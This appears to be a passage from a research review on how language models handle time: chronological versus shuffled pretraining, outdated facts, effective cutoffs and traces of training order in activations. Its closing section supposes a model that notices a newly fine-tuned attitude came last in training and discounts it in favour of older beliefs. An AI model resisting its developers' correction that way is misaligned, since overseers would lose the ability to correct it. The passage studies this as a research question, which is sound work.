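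A model trained on dated text can also learn which facts are likely to change. If an answer was the same every year from 2010 to 2018, the training data gives little evidence that it will differ in 2019. If the answer changed several times, the model can learn that it depends on the year. Dhingra and colleagues measured how confident a model trained with dates was in answers that were correct for 2018 as they moved the stated year from 2019 to 2029. Its confidence fell faster for facts that had more than one answer between 2010 and 2020. In a small test of 86 questions, the model was more uncertain about the future location of events such as the NBA All-Star Game than about the location of landmarks such as the Space Needle. From a stated year of about 2022 onwards, it also became less certain about the landmarks.

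T5 had some exposure to the later period, because it had originally trained on web text from April 2019. The year of publication is also only a rough guide to when something was true. It was still useful for most sentences that didn't mention a year from the training period, and only 3.9% of sentences did.

### Forecasting the next model from past ones

If a developer trains a model on one month of text after another and saves a copy each time, the saved copies (checkpoints) form a path through the space of possible parameters. Perhaps the path could be continued to produce a model for a month that hasn't happened yet. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea and some more cautious alternatives. If θ_t is the latest checkpoint, the three main methods are

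- averaging: θ_new = α_1 θ_1 + … + α_t θ_t, with weights that add up to 1
- downscaling: θ_new = α θ_t, with α between 0 and 1
- extrapolation: θ_new = θ_t + α(θ_t − θ_(t−1))

Averaging assumes that older checkpoints still hold something useful. Downscaling shrinks all the parameters slightly to make the model less confident. Extrapolation assumes that the parameters will keep moving in the direction of their last change. The researchers used only past data to choose α, picking the value that would have worked best for the period that had just ended.

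Two of the tasks were predicting and summarizing news text, with monthly data from 2012 to 2016 and tests up to 12 months ahead. The other four were classifying American yearbook portraits by gender, headlines by topic, scientific papers by field from their titles, and satellite images by land use. For these four, the researchers also tried a model trained on all data up to the current date, along with five established methods for coping with changing data. The table gives average accuracy on future years, in percent.

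| Method | Portraits | Headlines | Paper titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint | 92.64 | 70.59 | 47.34 | 32.27 |
| Downscaling | 92.62 | 70.60 | 47.34 | 32.27 |
| Averaging | 87.34 | 68.84 | 41.10 | 28.57 |
| Extrapolation | 81.83 | 66.27 | 40.72 | 12.51 |
| All data to date | 92.10 | 69.37 | 42.81 | 32.76 |

No method reliably beat the latest checkpoint. One of the established methods did slightly better on portraits (92.82%), and training on all the data did slightly better on satellite images, but both differences are within the variation between repeated runs. Of the three forecasting methods, only downscaling did not make results worse, but on the classification tasks the best α was 1, so it left the model practically unchanged. Downscaling reduced perplexity on the news tasks, but in a test of summarization over two future years, perplexity fell only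 from 7.58 to 7.56, while extrapolation raised it to 9.27.

On the summarization task, extrapolation failed even when the researchers chose α using data from the future. The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, which means that moving the model back toward its previous checkpoint would have worked better.

Part of the problem is that many different parameter settings give a neural network the same outputs, so its parameters can change between checkpoints in ways that don't follow changes in the world. In an artificial test where the data changed along a smooth curve, extrapolating from past checkpoints worked for linear regression, which has only one best setting, but did much worse for a small neural network. Starting each month's training from the previous checkpoint made the parameters change more smoothly and improved every method, but not enough to solve the problem.

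Extrapolating a model's parameters can work when the data stay the same. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how a model's parameters changed over the first 300 steps of reinforcement learning and projected that change forward. Scores on a mathematics contest rose until the projection reached about step 900 and then fell. That model was being trained towards a fixed goal, which news does not have. The 2016 checkpoints could not have contained the name of a minister appointed in 2017.

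### New facts, new words and changed frequencies

An old model can do badly on new text because facts have changed, the text contains new words, or familiar words and topics have become more or less common. When a country gets a new prime minister, the answer the model learned becomes wrong. A new word such as "Novichok" gets a very low probability the first time it appears, though the model can copy it after that. In *Mind the Gap*, perplexity on new words was 695 at their first appearance in a document and 76 at their second, if the first was still within the model's memory.

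It is less obvious when people start using a word more or less often without changing its meaning. Loureiro and colleagues had their models complete "I keep forgetting to bring a". The early 2020 model ranked "bag" as the most likely completion, and the next two quarterly models ranked "mask" first. If a model gives "mask" a probability of 2% where people now write it 20% of the time, its loss on each occurrence is 3.9, compared with 1.6 if it had predicted 20%.

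New words probably explain less than half of the decline. Lazaridou and colleagues counted 287 words that were new or had become at least five times as frequent, and these appeared 87,636 times in the WMT news test documents. That is about 0.7% of the text if the documents were of average length. The model trained on earlier text had a perplexity of 110 on these words, so they add about 0.03 to its average loss per word. The gap between its loss and the control's was 0.06, so these words could explain at most about half of it, and only if the control predicted every one of them with certainty.

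Models don't seem to do much worse on newly written text when its content is old. Zhu and colleagues found that loss stayed flat on new Wikipedia articles but rose on BBC news. In samples of both, GPT-4o classified 98% of the Wikipedia text as being about historical matters and 92% of the BBC text as being about recent ones.

Later material can also be harder. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), nine current models all scored 6 to 24 points lower on the newest puzzles than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. Grok 4.7 had the largest drop, but a lack of newer training data can't be the reason, because its stated cutoff of June 2026 is late enough to cover the newest puzzles.

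### Where changed norms fit

Norms can change without any new facts or words. Someone could have written "caning is unacceptable" in 1900, but more people write it now, so a shift in norms looks mostly like a change in frequency. It also resembles a changed fact, such as a club's new head coach, because the usual answer to an undated question is now different. But a club normally has only one head coach at a time, while people can argue for and against caning for decades.

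This kind of change may barely affect perplexity, because the opening of an article often reveals which side the writer is on, and a model trained on text from both sides can then predict the rest fairly well. Lazaridou and colleagues found that their model predicted "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter" poorly, and they warned that old models might describe such movements in outdated or biased language. But their experiments measured only how well the model predicted words, and "MeToo" was a new word, which may explain the poor predictions.

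Hate-speech detection is closer to a test of norms, because the correct answer depends on what people consider hateful. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The best, GPT-4o, scored 0.76 out of 1 at identifying hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022. The researchers did not try to separate changes in what people find offensive from changes in topic or in the meaning of words such as "gammon", which went from meaning a kind of ham to being a political insult.

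Much of that fall probably happened because hateful posts were rarer in the 2022 sample, and F1 scores tend to fall when the category being detected becomes rarer. Hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample but only 29% of the 2022 sample, judging by the scores of one model that apparently labeled every post harmless. If GPT-4o had made errors at the same rates in both years, its score would still have dropped to about 0.63. Its training data also ran to October 2023, later than any of the posts, so this doesn't test how it handles text written after its training data.

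These benchmarks test whether a model can predict a text, name an officeholder or apply a label. They don't measure default values, and a model could do badly on articles from 2024 and still condemn caning when asked. *Mind the Gap* and the yearly web models changed which years were in the training data, so they can't show what would happen if a model saw the same years in a different order.

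## Chronological against shuffled pretraining: which facts the model treats as current

A model trained on shuffled text usually recalls facts from a few years before its cutoff better than facts from the final year of its training data. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) measured this lag with TAQA, 20,148 questions drawn from Wikipedia tables. Each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had training data up to September 2022, but when the questions didn't specify a year, its answers matched the facts of 2019 best.

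Each answer received a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words it shared with the correct one. The largest Llama 2 model scored 17.2 against the facts of 2022, and 55.9 when each answer was graded against whichever year it fitted best. Choosing the best of up to 24 years raises the score, but the gap suggests that many of the wrong answers had once been right.

The model had still stored some of the 2022 facts. The researchers fine-tuned it on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, again without mentioning a year, and its score on questions from other Wikipedia pages rose from 17.2 to 27.9. Stating the year in the prompt, along with five worked examples, gave 27.4. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not move the model toward recent facts, so practice with the question format can't explain the gain. But the model scored higher when tuned to 2019 than to 2022. It had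 apparently stored fewer of the newer facts, and it often gave an older answer even when it had stored the newer one.

### The effective cutoff

A model's effective cutoff is the date that its knowledge best matches. To estimate it, Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the model's perplexity on the opening of each version and averaged the results by month. They took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

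A model can have a different effective cutoff for each kind of text. For *New York Times* articles, the tested models' effective cutoffs matched the end of their training data. Newspapers seldom rewrite an article after publishing it, whereas a Wikipedia article goes through many versions, and copies of old ones remain on other websites. The developers of one Falcon model removed every wikipedia.org page from its training data, but the model still matched Wikipedia as of around January 2020 because other websites had copied the articles.

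The Pythia models provide the best evidence about the cause. Their training set, the Pile, includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, which its makers deliberately repeated three times. Pythia's perplexity has a sharp low point in that month. A second set of Pythia models, trained on the Pile without the repeats, has an earlier and less distinct effective cutoff. Model size, from 460 million to 12 billion parameters, did not affect the date. The effective cutoff evidently depended more on how often each version occurred in the data than on the date of the newest version.

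Some recent work uses "effective cutoff" differently, to mean roughly where a model's knowledge ends. *Re-Search* (2026) lists an effective cutoff of July 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open model, based on an audit of its behavior, although the developer's documents indicate about May 2025. *HindsightBench* (2026) reports measured cutoffs of June 2025 for GPT-5.5 and October 2025 for Claude Sonnet 5. *LLMLagBench* tests for the same boundary with questions about recent events. A model whose knowledge ends in mid-2025 might still name a coach who left in 2022 as the current one.

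### A chronological run and a shuffled run

Fabre and colleagues tested whether training on data in date order removes the lag. They trained two models of 6 billion parameters on Common Crawl text in 24 European languages, each for 2.5 trillion tokens. They trained the shuffled model on snapshots from 2020 to 2024, and the chronological model on snapshots from 2018 to 2025 in sequence, with about 315 billion tokens from each year.

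At the end of each year's segment, the researchers copied the chronological model and trained the copy for 30,000 steps at a falling learning rate, while the main run continued. Without this "cooldown", the copies would have done worse for reasons unrelated to dates. This produced eight finished models, one with training data ending in each year from 2018 to 2025. The researchers also made finished copies of the shuffled model at the same token counts.

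They also built a test called KairosQA from 17 million dated statements in Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia. They kept only relations whose answer had changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025, and then only the 20% of subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, so that a wrong answer would be less likely to mean that the subject was missing from the model's training data. This left 7,167 pairs of a subject and a relation, such as the Charlotte Hornets and their head coach. They turned each pair into a question with a slot for the year. Of the questions about 2024, 38% concern membership of sports teams, 22% awards, 15% head coaches and 13% other positions.

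The ranking version of the test offers four answers. The researchers divide each answer's log-probability by its number of characters so that long names aren't at a disadvantage, and the model scores a point if the correct answer ranks highest. Guessing scores about 25%. The researchers draw the wrong answers from neighboring years first, so the model has to know who coached the team in that year, not just who has ever coached it.

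In the free-text version, the model writes an answer and receives an F1 score, which combines the share of its words that are in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that it wrote. If the answer is "Charles Lee" and the model writes "Lee", the first share is 1, the second is ½, and F1 is 0.67. This format is closer to ordinary use, but it can penalize a model for a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question.

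### What the two models knew

On general tests of language and knowledge, the shuffled model scored higher for about the first half of training. The chronological model caught up in the final third and finished level or slightly ahead. Training in date order therefore seems not to have reduced general ability by the end of the run, although a developer who stopped early would have had a weaker model than with shuffled data.

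The two models differed much more on KairosQA. The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020. Its accuracy fell steeply for later years, almost to chance for 2024, although it had trained on snapshots from that year. More training did not help, and early checkpoints had nearly the same pattern of scores as the final model.

Each chronological model scored highest on the year before its data ended, possibly because people keep writing about a year's events after it ends. For example, a coach appointed in November 2023 appears in few pages from 2023 and many from 2024. The table gives the ranking accuracy, in percent, of the final chronological model and of a model made by averaging the yearly models' parameters with equal weight.

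| Year in the question | Final chronological model | Average of yearly models |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34.1 | 29.7 |
| 2019 | 33.2 | 29.0 |
| 2020 | 32.4 | 26.9 |
| 2021 | 33.8 | 25.3 |
| 2022 | 35.2 | 25.2 |
| 2023 | 38.2 | 24.4 |
| 2024 | 38.6 | 24.6 |
| 2025 | 38.3 | 23.7 |

With more than 6,000 questions for each year, the six-point gap between 2020 and 2024 is too large to be sampling error, while the difference between 2024 and 2025 is too small to be meaningful. But the model still picks a wrong name for more than six in ten of the 2024 questions. When it answered those questions in free text, its F1 was about 0.4 for the most popular tenth of subjects and 0.10 to 0.15 for the less popular half, even though those subjects had also passed the popularity filter.

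Several other open models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3, also did worse as the questions became more recent. Within a family, larger models scored higher for every year but declined in the same way. On questions about 2023 onward, the chronological model beat considerably larger models. The comparison is a little unfair to Llama 3.1 because its data ended in December 2023, and no ordering of that data would have taught it who took over a team in 2024.

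The chronological model had lost some of its older knowledge, and attempts to restore it had little success. Averaging the yearly models made the results worse for every year, including the oldest. Averaging had also failed for Madaan and colleagues. Fabre and colleagues also repeated the final cooldown on half 2025 text and half educational text from a 2020 crawl. This slightly improved the ranking scores for older years but not the free-text scores, and it lowered performance on 2021 to 2025.

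Weight decay alone would cause much more forgetting than the final model shows. Fabre and colleagues set it at 0.025, a quarter of the usual 0.1, so an update takes about 168 billion tokens to shrink to 37% of its original size, four times the earlier estimate. Even at this rate, five more years of snapshots would reduce the last updates from the 2020 segment to roughly 0.01% of their original size. Yet the final model answers 32.4% of the 2020 questions correctly, clearly above chance. Later text must have renewed some of that knowledge, through either pages from 2020 that were still online or new writing about that year.

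### What the comparison shows about order

The two runs differ in the years their data covers as well as in its order, because Fabre and colleagues had trained the shuffled model before the project began. The most important difference here is that only the chronological run included snapshots from 2025, and pages from 2025 also describe 2024. A fairer comparison uses the chronological model whose data ended in 2024, as the shuffled model's did. That chronological model still did best on 2023, whereas the shuffled model's performance on that year was already well below its peak.

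The amount of recent text can't explain the difference either. The shuffled model probably trained on more text from 2024 than the chronological model did, yet it knew less about that year. If the shuffled run drew evenly on its five years, it included about 500 billion tokens from the 2024 snapshots, compared with about 315 billion in the chronological run.

The effect of date order is harder to separate from the effect of what came last. Fabre and colleagues report no run in reverse order. A model trained on shuffled snapshots from 2018 to 2023 and then on 2024 might know the facts of 2024 just as well, in which case the order of the earlier years would not matter. The 2021 model that they cooled on 2024 text could have helped settle this, but they report only its score on general tests. Its accuracy on KairosQA's 2024 questions would have shown how much a final 126 billion tokens can contribute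 without the two years in between. Using 2020 text for half of the final cooldown moved the ranking scores toward 2020, which suggests that the last stretch matters.

KairosQA also doesn't directly test which facts a model treats as current, because every question states a year. A model that has learned to associate Lee with 2024 will do well on the 2024 questions, but so will one that ignores the year and always gives the newest name it has learned. TAQA's undated questions would better test the default answer. Fabre and colleagues tried them, but nearly all the models scored between 1.5 and 10 out of 100, with differences too small to interpret. The default answer therefore remains largely untested at this scale, although it is what most users see when they ask who coaches a team.

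### The same facts in both orders

*Specialists Learn Faster* solves some of these problems by using invented people. The researchers generated 1,000 records for each of 25,000 people, dated between 2000 and 2024. Each record gives the person's birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. Birthdays never change, while the typical person changes employer ten times. The researchers trained models with 110 million parameters on the same records in chronological and shuffled order, with and without a year at the start of each record. They also trained larger models, with up to 682 million parameters, on records of more invented people.

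The models trained in date order knew the latest facts well but did poorly on earlier years, even when both the records and the questions stated the year. The models trained on shuffled, dated records did well on every year. The paper's explanation is that the year is a weak cue when records come in date order, and measurements of the data support this. In date order, a person's value for a given attribute stayed the same from one record to the next about 99% of the time, and knowing the year reduced uncertainty about the value by at most 0.01 bits per record, compared with 0.69 bits in shuffled data. The researchers also copied the models' internal activity on a question about 2024 into their processing of the same question about an earlier year. The shuffled model used the year early and strongly, while the chronological model gave it little weight.

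So the chronological model in the Fabre study may also have made little use of the year in the question. If it scored 34.1% on 2018, it must have used the year to some extent, unless the newest name was missing from the options for such an old question. Real snapshots also contain articles from many years, so training on them rewards learning what a date means more than training on a steady stream of records from 2015 does.

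The small models also provide something close to the missing reverse-order test. They trained on the records five times, starting again from 2000 each time they reached the end of 2024. After each restart, their knowledge of the early years came back and their knowledge of the late years faded. The models favored whichever years they had just trained on, whether the newest or the oldest. For these models, at least, training position explains the recency effect, and the date itself has no special influence.

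The model answered both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present well only when the researchers shuffled the older records and kept the recent ones, from 2021 to 2024, in date order. They then used a similar method on Gemma 2, an already trained Google model with 9 billion parameters. Its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%, though some of that gain came from exposure to the facts, because the added records contained the answers.

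When the researchers later changed a fact or added a new person, the chronological models also needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn it. They attribute this mainly to larger gradients at the start of the update. The reduction grew with model size, but even the largest model had only 682 million parameters, and the training data repeated facts hundreds of times in nearly the same words, which is rare in ordinary web text.

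### Why older facts can outnumber newer ones

Fabre and colleagues suggest that shuffled models lag because Common Crawl repeats old facts across its snapshots. Suppose 100 articles from 2019 name A as a club's coach, 100 articles from 2024 name B, and all of them stay online. If a crawler copies every page once a year from 2020 to 2024, it collects 500 copies that name A and 100 that name B.

| | Documents naming A | Documents naming B | Share naming B |
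|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2023 snapshots | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 snapshot | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| All snapshots shuffled together | 500 | 100 | 17% |

Journalists wrote equally often about both coaches, but mentions of A outnumber mentions of B five to one in the shuffled data. A chronological run ends on a snapshot in which the two are level. B would lead in that snapshot only if people had written more about the club in 2024, or if some of the older pages had disappeared or been corrected.

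The same counting predicts a gradual decline. A crawler can collect an article from 2021 in four of the five snapshots, one from 2022 in three, and one from 2023 in two. The shuffled model's accuracy does fall after 2020, the first year of its snapshots. Training longer on the same mixture doesn't change these proportions, which would explain why more training didn't help. But this simple count doesn't explain the separate peak in 2015.

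Fabre and colleagues also do not report how often the facts in KairosQA occur in their data. Their filtering removed paragraphs made up mostly of lines it had already processed. If it compared lines across snapshots, it would have removed many exact copies, and the repetition would have to come from altered copies and from new articles that mention old facts. The two versions of Pythia show that repetition can move an effective cutoff, but it is not known whether repetition explains the whole lag in this case.

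### When a model has stored both answers

If a model has stored both the old fact and the new one, developers could in principle correct an outdated answer without teaching it anything new. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to count such cases. They tested four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, none of them post-trained, on 8,746 changes of officeholder from Wikidata. These covered heads of state, heads of government, chairpersons, chief executives and head coaches.

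The models gave the older name a higher probability than the newer one in 53% to 54% of cases. This is weak evidence of a preference for the past, because it is close to the 50% expected by chance and the models probably didn't know many of the officeholders. The researchers therefore kept only the cases in which a model could plausibly produce the newer name when the question included a date. Their threshold was an average log-probability of −3 per token, or a probability of about 5% per token. Between 28% and 66% of the cases passed, depending on the model.

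Among those, they looked for cases in which the model preferred the older name when no date was given and the newer name when one was. These made up 4.1% of the remaining cases for the smallest model and 10.3% for Llama 3.1. The rate was higher for heads of state, reaching 23.5% in one model. Of the 1,287 cases that at least one model got wrong in this way, only six were common to all four models.

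Hossain and colleagues describe the problem as a preference for the older fact rather than a gap in knowledge, which is right for the cases they selected but covers only a small part of the outdated answers. Llama 3.1 preferred the older name in roughly 4,700 cases, and only 596 of them, about one in eight, met their selection criteria. In the rest, the newer name was too improbable even with a date, or the date did not make the model prefer it.

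A short prefix with a date, such as "In 2024:", produced the newer name in 61% to 81% of the selected cases. The figure is high partly because the researchers had selected cases in which a longer phrase with a date already worked. A more informative comparison is with a prompt asking for "the current, most up-to-date fact", which worked in only 15% to 42% of the same cases. Training text from many years includes thousands of articles that call different people the current president, so the word "current" may be a weak indication of which year is meant.

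The researchers also took the model's internal activity from the dated question and inserted it at a single layer while the model processed the undated one. This switched 72% to 85% of the answers to the newer name, which shows that both answers are available in the same parameters and that the date helps select between them.

These results don't show why models default to the older answer. Hossain and colleagues suspect that models have read it more often, but they did not count the occurrences or compare models trained in different orders. For the three larger models, the conflicts were most common for posts that changed hands in 2020 and 2021. This fits the frequency explanation quite well, because someone who took office in those years appears in enough later text for the model to have learned the name, but perhaps not enough for it to prefer that name to the predecessor's. The test also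 relied on ranking two names. When generating free text, these models often continued with a definition or something else that wasn't a name.

### What happens when training texts disagree

Document counts explain the lag only if models follow the majority when texts contradict each other. Models might instead find the correct answer, since wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* with 5,000 mathematics problems. Each appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random. In others a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, so the wrong answers were consistent with each other.

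Comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer gives a misleading result when the errors are random. Suppose a model copies the frequencies in the data and gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, while the other 50% is spread over ten possible errors. The correct answer then beats each error by ten to one, although the model has no preference for correct answers in general. Krestnikov avoided this by adding up all the errors that the generator could have produced:

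share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + …)

A model that only copies frequencies scores 50% on this measure. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters modestly preferred the correct answer, scoring 59.0%. With the consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when the answers were of equal length. Models of up to 3 billion parameters also stayed close to 50% when a single rule produced the errors. When the false rule affected only the first step of a calculation, the correct answer had a small advantage that Krestnikov could not explain.

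Once consistent errors were in the majority, the model usually preferred the false answer. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions used the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Each problem here has only one possible false answer, so comparing pairs is fair. Random errors were less harmful. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer still had a share of 36%, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency.

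Krestnikov found that models trained on Wikipedia text also showed no preference for the truth over consistent errors. He replaced names throughout half of the training text by a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models preferred the true version of a new paragraph in 46% to 49% of cases.

An outdated fact resembles the consistent error. Journalists in 2019 all gave the same name for the club's coach, and that name fits the match reports, interviews and team lists of the time. The old pages are no harder to predict than the new ones, so training gives the model no reason to discount them, and the model should favor the more frequent name. Typing errors and invented names would be closer to random errors. Krestnikov's models were small and worked mostly on artificial mathematics, and he did not vary the order of the data, so his percentages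 don't show how a large model would treat a five-to-one majority for coach A.

None of these experiments measured norms, so extending the comparison to them is conjecture. An attitude that most writers of a period shared is also consistent across many texts, and a model would not generally filter it out just because later writers rejected it.

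## Whether a model registers when it learned something

A model that has stored both an old fact and its replacement could choose between them more easily if it had a record of which it learned later. Training changes the model's parameters without recording the step number, but Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found in *Fresh in memory* that a model's internal activity can still reveal the order in which it learned things.

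### Six sets of invented names

The researchers took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced every name with an invented one, so that the model couldn't use what it had already learned about them. Each invented name was either a random string such as "sjdhf" or a phrase such as "prickly cyan mouse". In a training example, the question might be when sjdhf was born and the answer "1st century BC". They divided the names into six similar sets and fine-tuned Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model on one set after another, with five passes over each.

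They then asked the finished model about the names in a form it had not met during fine-tuning, such as "What does sjdhf mean?" For each question they recorded the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, and averaged them over all the names in a set. If c_k is the average for set k, its position along a line is

position of set k = c_k · (c_1 − c_6)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The researchers averaged the difference c_1 − c_6 over two training runs and several test questions.

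The six sets fell along this line in the order of training. The first and last sets define the line, so their places are expected, but the method does not force the middle four into order. The order also held in two other runs that the researchers had not used to compute the line. A line based only on sets 5 and 6 also ordered all six sets correctly, but lines based on neighboring early sets misplaced a few.

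Averages can line up neatly even when the individual names overlap a great deal, as they did in this case. To find out how much a single name reveals, the researchers trained linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations h and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that the name comes from the later of two sets, and w and b are numbers fitted to examples whose set is known. The language model stays unchanged. The researchers fitted each probe on 80% of the names and tested it on the other 20%, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing names. The table gives the percent accuracy for each pair of sets. Guessing would score 50%.

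| | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Set 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 52 | 59 | 71 | 84 | 91 |
| Set 2 | | 53 | 65 | 80 | 90 |
| Set 3 | | | 55 | 73 | 85 |
| Set 4 | | | | 62 | 78 |
| Set 5 | | | | | 62 |

The probe distinguished the first set from the last for nine in ten names, but it could barely separate the first three sets from one another. The signal therefore separates recent from older material much better than it dates the older material. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found similar results in the Qwen2.5 family, and probes reached about 85% accuracy on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned with a method that needs less compute.

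### What the direction tracks

The direction follows a document's position in training, not the date it was written. If a model were fine-tuned on a Victorian school manual last, the manual would presumably fall at the recent end.

To test whether a set's position on the line reflected its first or latest exposure, the researchers trained the finished model again on one of the earlier sets. That set moved to the most recent end, which rules out the date of first exposure as the explanation. Some of the sets that had originally followed it also moved in that direction, and their order reversed. When one set received 15 passes instead of five, it moved further toward the recent end. Names the model had never seen lay beyond the oldest set, at least when the researchers chose the line to separate seen names from unseen ones.

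Recency doesn't explain everything. The researchers trained the model for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together, after which it had seen every set equally recently. Probes could still distinguish the first set from the last with about 63% accuracy for the random strings, down from over 90%, and about 60% for the natural phrases, down from about 80%. The average time of all exposures doesn't explain the results well either, because accuracy stayed mostly flat after the first few mixed passes instead of continuing to fall. The researchers suggest that the difference persists because it does no harm, so nothing in training pushes the model to remove it. They had also switched off weight decay, which might otherwise have removed it. They leave open exactly what the direction represents.

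The researchers tested a simpler explanation, that the probe detects confidence, since a model may be more confident about names it learned recently. Before fitting the probe, they matched the early and late names on six measures of the activations, including their overall size, and separately on seven measures of the model's output, including how spread out its probabilities were. At most of the last ten token positions, matching reduced accuracy no more than discarding the same number of names at random. At one position, the probe still scored about 70% even though the two groups had the same average activation size.

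The post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* suggests a related explanation. It reports that a linear formula applied to the activations of Llama-3.2-1B could recover fairly well the score the model had just given to the correct token. If the model predicts recent names better, a probe might be detecting that accuracy. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues had also matched names on how well the model predicted the preceding tokens, and the probe's accuracy hardly changed at most positions. Matching on the variety and uncertainty of the text that the model went on to write lowered the probe's accuracy by several points. Confidence therefore explains part of the signal, and perhaps more if these measurements capture it badly.

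Probes did much worse at detecting when the model had seen a particular statement. In another experiment, every name appeared in both training stages but with different questions, so the model might learn a person's birth date in one stage and occupation in the other. Probes identified the stage of a given question only about 60% of the time, and the signal disappeared after mixed training. This matters for updated facts because when a club changes coach, its name appears in both old and new text, and only the statement about the coach changes.

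### Traces of order in ordinary pretraining

Shuffled pretraining also leaves a trace of its order, though it is quite unlike fine-tuning in six separate blocks. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this trace to test whether one model derives from another. They compared the training position of passages from the Pythia and OLMo models' training data with the probability the finished model gave each passage. Later passages tended to have higher probabilities. The correlations were only between 0.001 and 0.1, so position explains at most about 1% of the variation, and detecting the effect takes many passages.

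The trace is nonetheless durable. In one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens.

*The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes how such a trace can arise. When OLMo 2 trained on one inserted passage, its loss on that passage fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 over the next 25 steps, then slowly rose to between 2.50 and 2.55. Passages from late in training have had less time to fade. Pythia's exactly memorized passages were spread evenly across its training, and Potts, a co-author of the provenance study, suggests this is probably because requiring a perfect copy hides small differences in probability. Even so, probability is a poor guide to when a model saw a passage, because in experiments by Bergsma and colleagues the best-retained batches often came before the end of the run.

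These statistics show that an outsider who has the training order can find traces of it in the model's probabilities, but not that the activations contain a usable direction for when pretraining material was learned. One hint that they might is that the lines from separate fine-tuning runs were roughly parallel, as if the direction had existed before fine-tuning began. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test whether this direction also orders the pretraining data.

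Shuffled pretraining scatters the documents that mention a well-known fact throughout the run, so the fact has no single training position. In chronological pretraining, a coach mentioned only in the last snapshots would appear later in training than one mentioned since the first. But a probe trained on such a model might learn which names belong to 2024 instead of when the model learned them, and researchers would need a run in reverse order to rule that out.

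### Learning the sequence of the documents

Models can also learn which document tends to follow which. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned a billion-parameter Pythia model on 100 news articles in a fixed order, taking ten steps on each article and going through the sequence five times. Each step used only one article.

Training on the first article reduced its loss, and the loss rose again as training moved on to other articles, which is ordinary forgetting. On the second pass, however, it peaked at around article 60 and then began to fall, although the model had not yet returned to the first article. The researchers call this anticipatory recovery. They measure it as the share of the forgetting that has disappeared before the article returns:

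recovery = (highest loss − loss just before return) / (highest loss − loss just after the previous training)

The model recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass. When the researchers reshuffled the other articles on every pass, the loss on the first article kept rising until the model trained on it again. Recovery was much stronger at 410 million parameters than at 160 million, and models trained from scratch also showed a weaker recovery.

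A toy model helps to explain how this can happen without any stored list of articles. Give each article i a fixed vector x_i, let a slowly changing matrix P turn it into a representation P x_i, and let a vector w hold whatever the model has just learned. The loss in the simplest version is

½ ‖P x_i − w‖²

Training on article i changes P slightly to bring P x_i closer to w, and then sets w equal to P x_i. When training reaches article i + 1, w still holds the representation of article i, so the next change to P pulls the two articles' representations together. After several passes, the representations form a ring in training order, and training on one article also helps with its neighbors. In the real models, training on an article helped with the articles before it nearly as much as with those after it, so the effect looks more like a learned similarity between neighbors than a prediction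 of what comes next.

The 2026 follow-up *Is your LLM a Sequence Model on the Training History?* found evidence of something closer to prediction. It pretrained models on examples from one class for several steps before moving to the next class. The models anticipated upcoming classes, even in a case where the next class depended on the previous two, and anticipation was associated with lower training loss.

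Chronological pretraining usually goes through the years only once, so it lacks the repeating sequence of the news experiment, though elections and sports seasons do recur. The follow-up also found that structured order changed how closely related the classes appeared. A chronological model might similarly treat subjects that were in the news together as more alike, but this is a guess.

### Could a model discount what it learned last?

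Suppose a model defends caning, and developers fine-tune it to condemn the practice. If the model could detect that it learned the new attitude only in the last stage of training, it might give that attitude less weight and fall back on the old one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this possibility for beliefs that developers implant by fine-tuning. This could happen only if the model's activations encode the order in which it learned things, and the model can read that order and uses it to settle conflicts.

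The six-set experiment supports the first premise for invented names. For the second, the researchers took a model fine-tuned in two stages and trained it further to say which stage a name came from. It was right for 79.8% of the names that were not in this extra training. A model can therefore learn to report the stage when it is trained on thousands of correct answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models use this information otherwise, but they point out that a model might learn to use it if that lowered its training loss.

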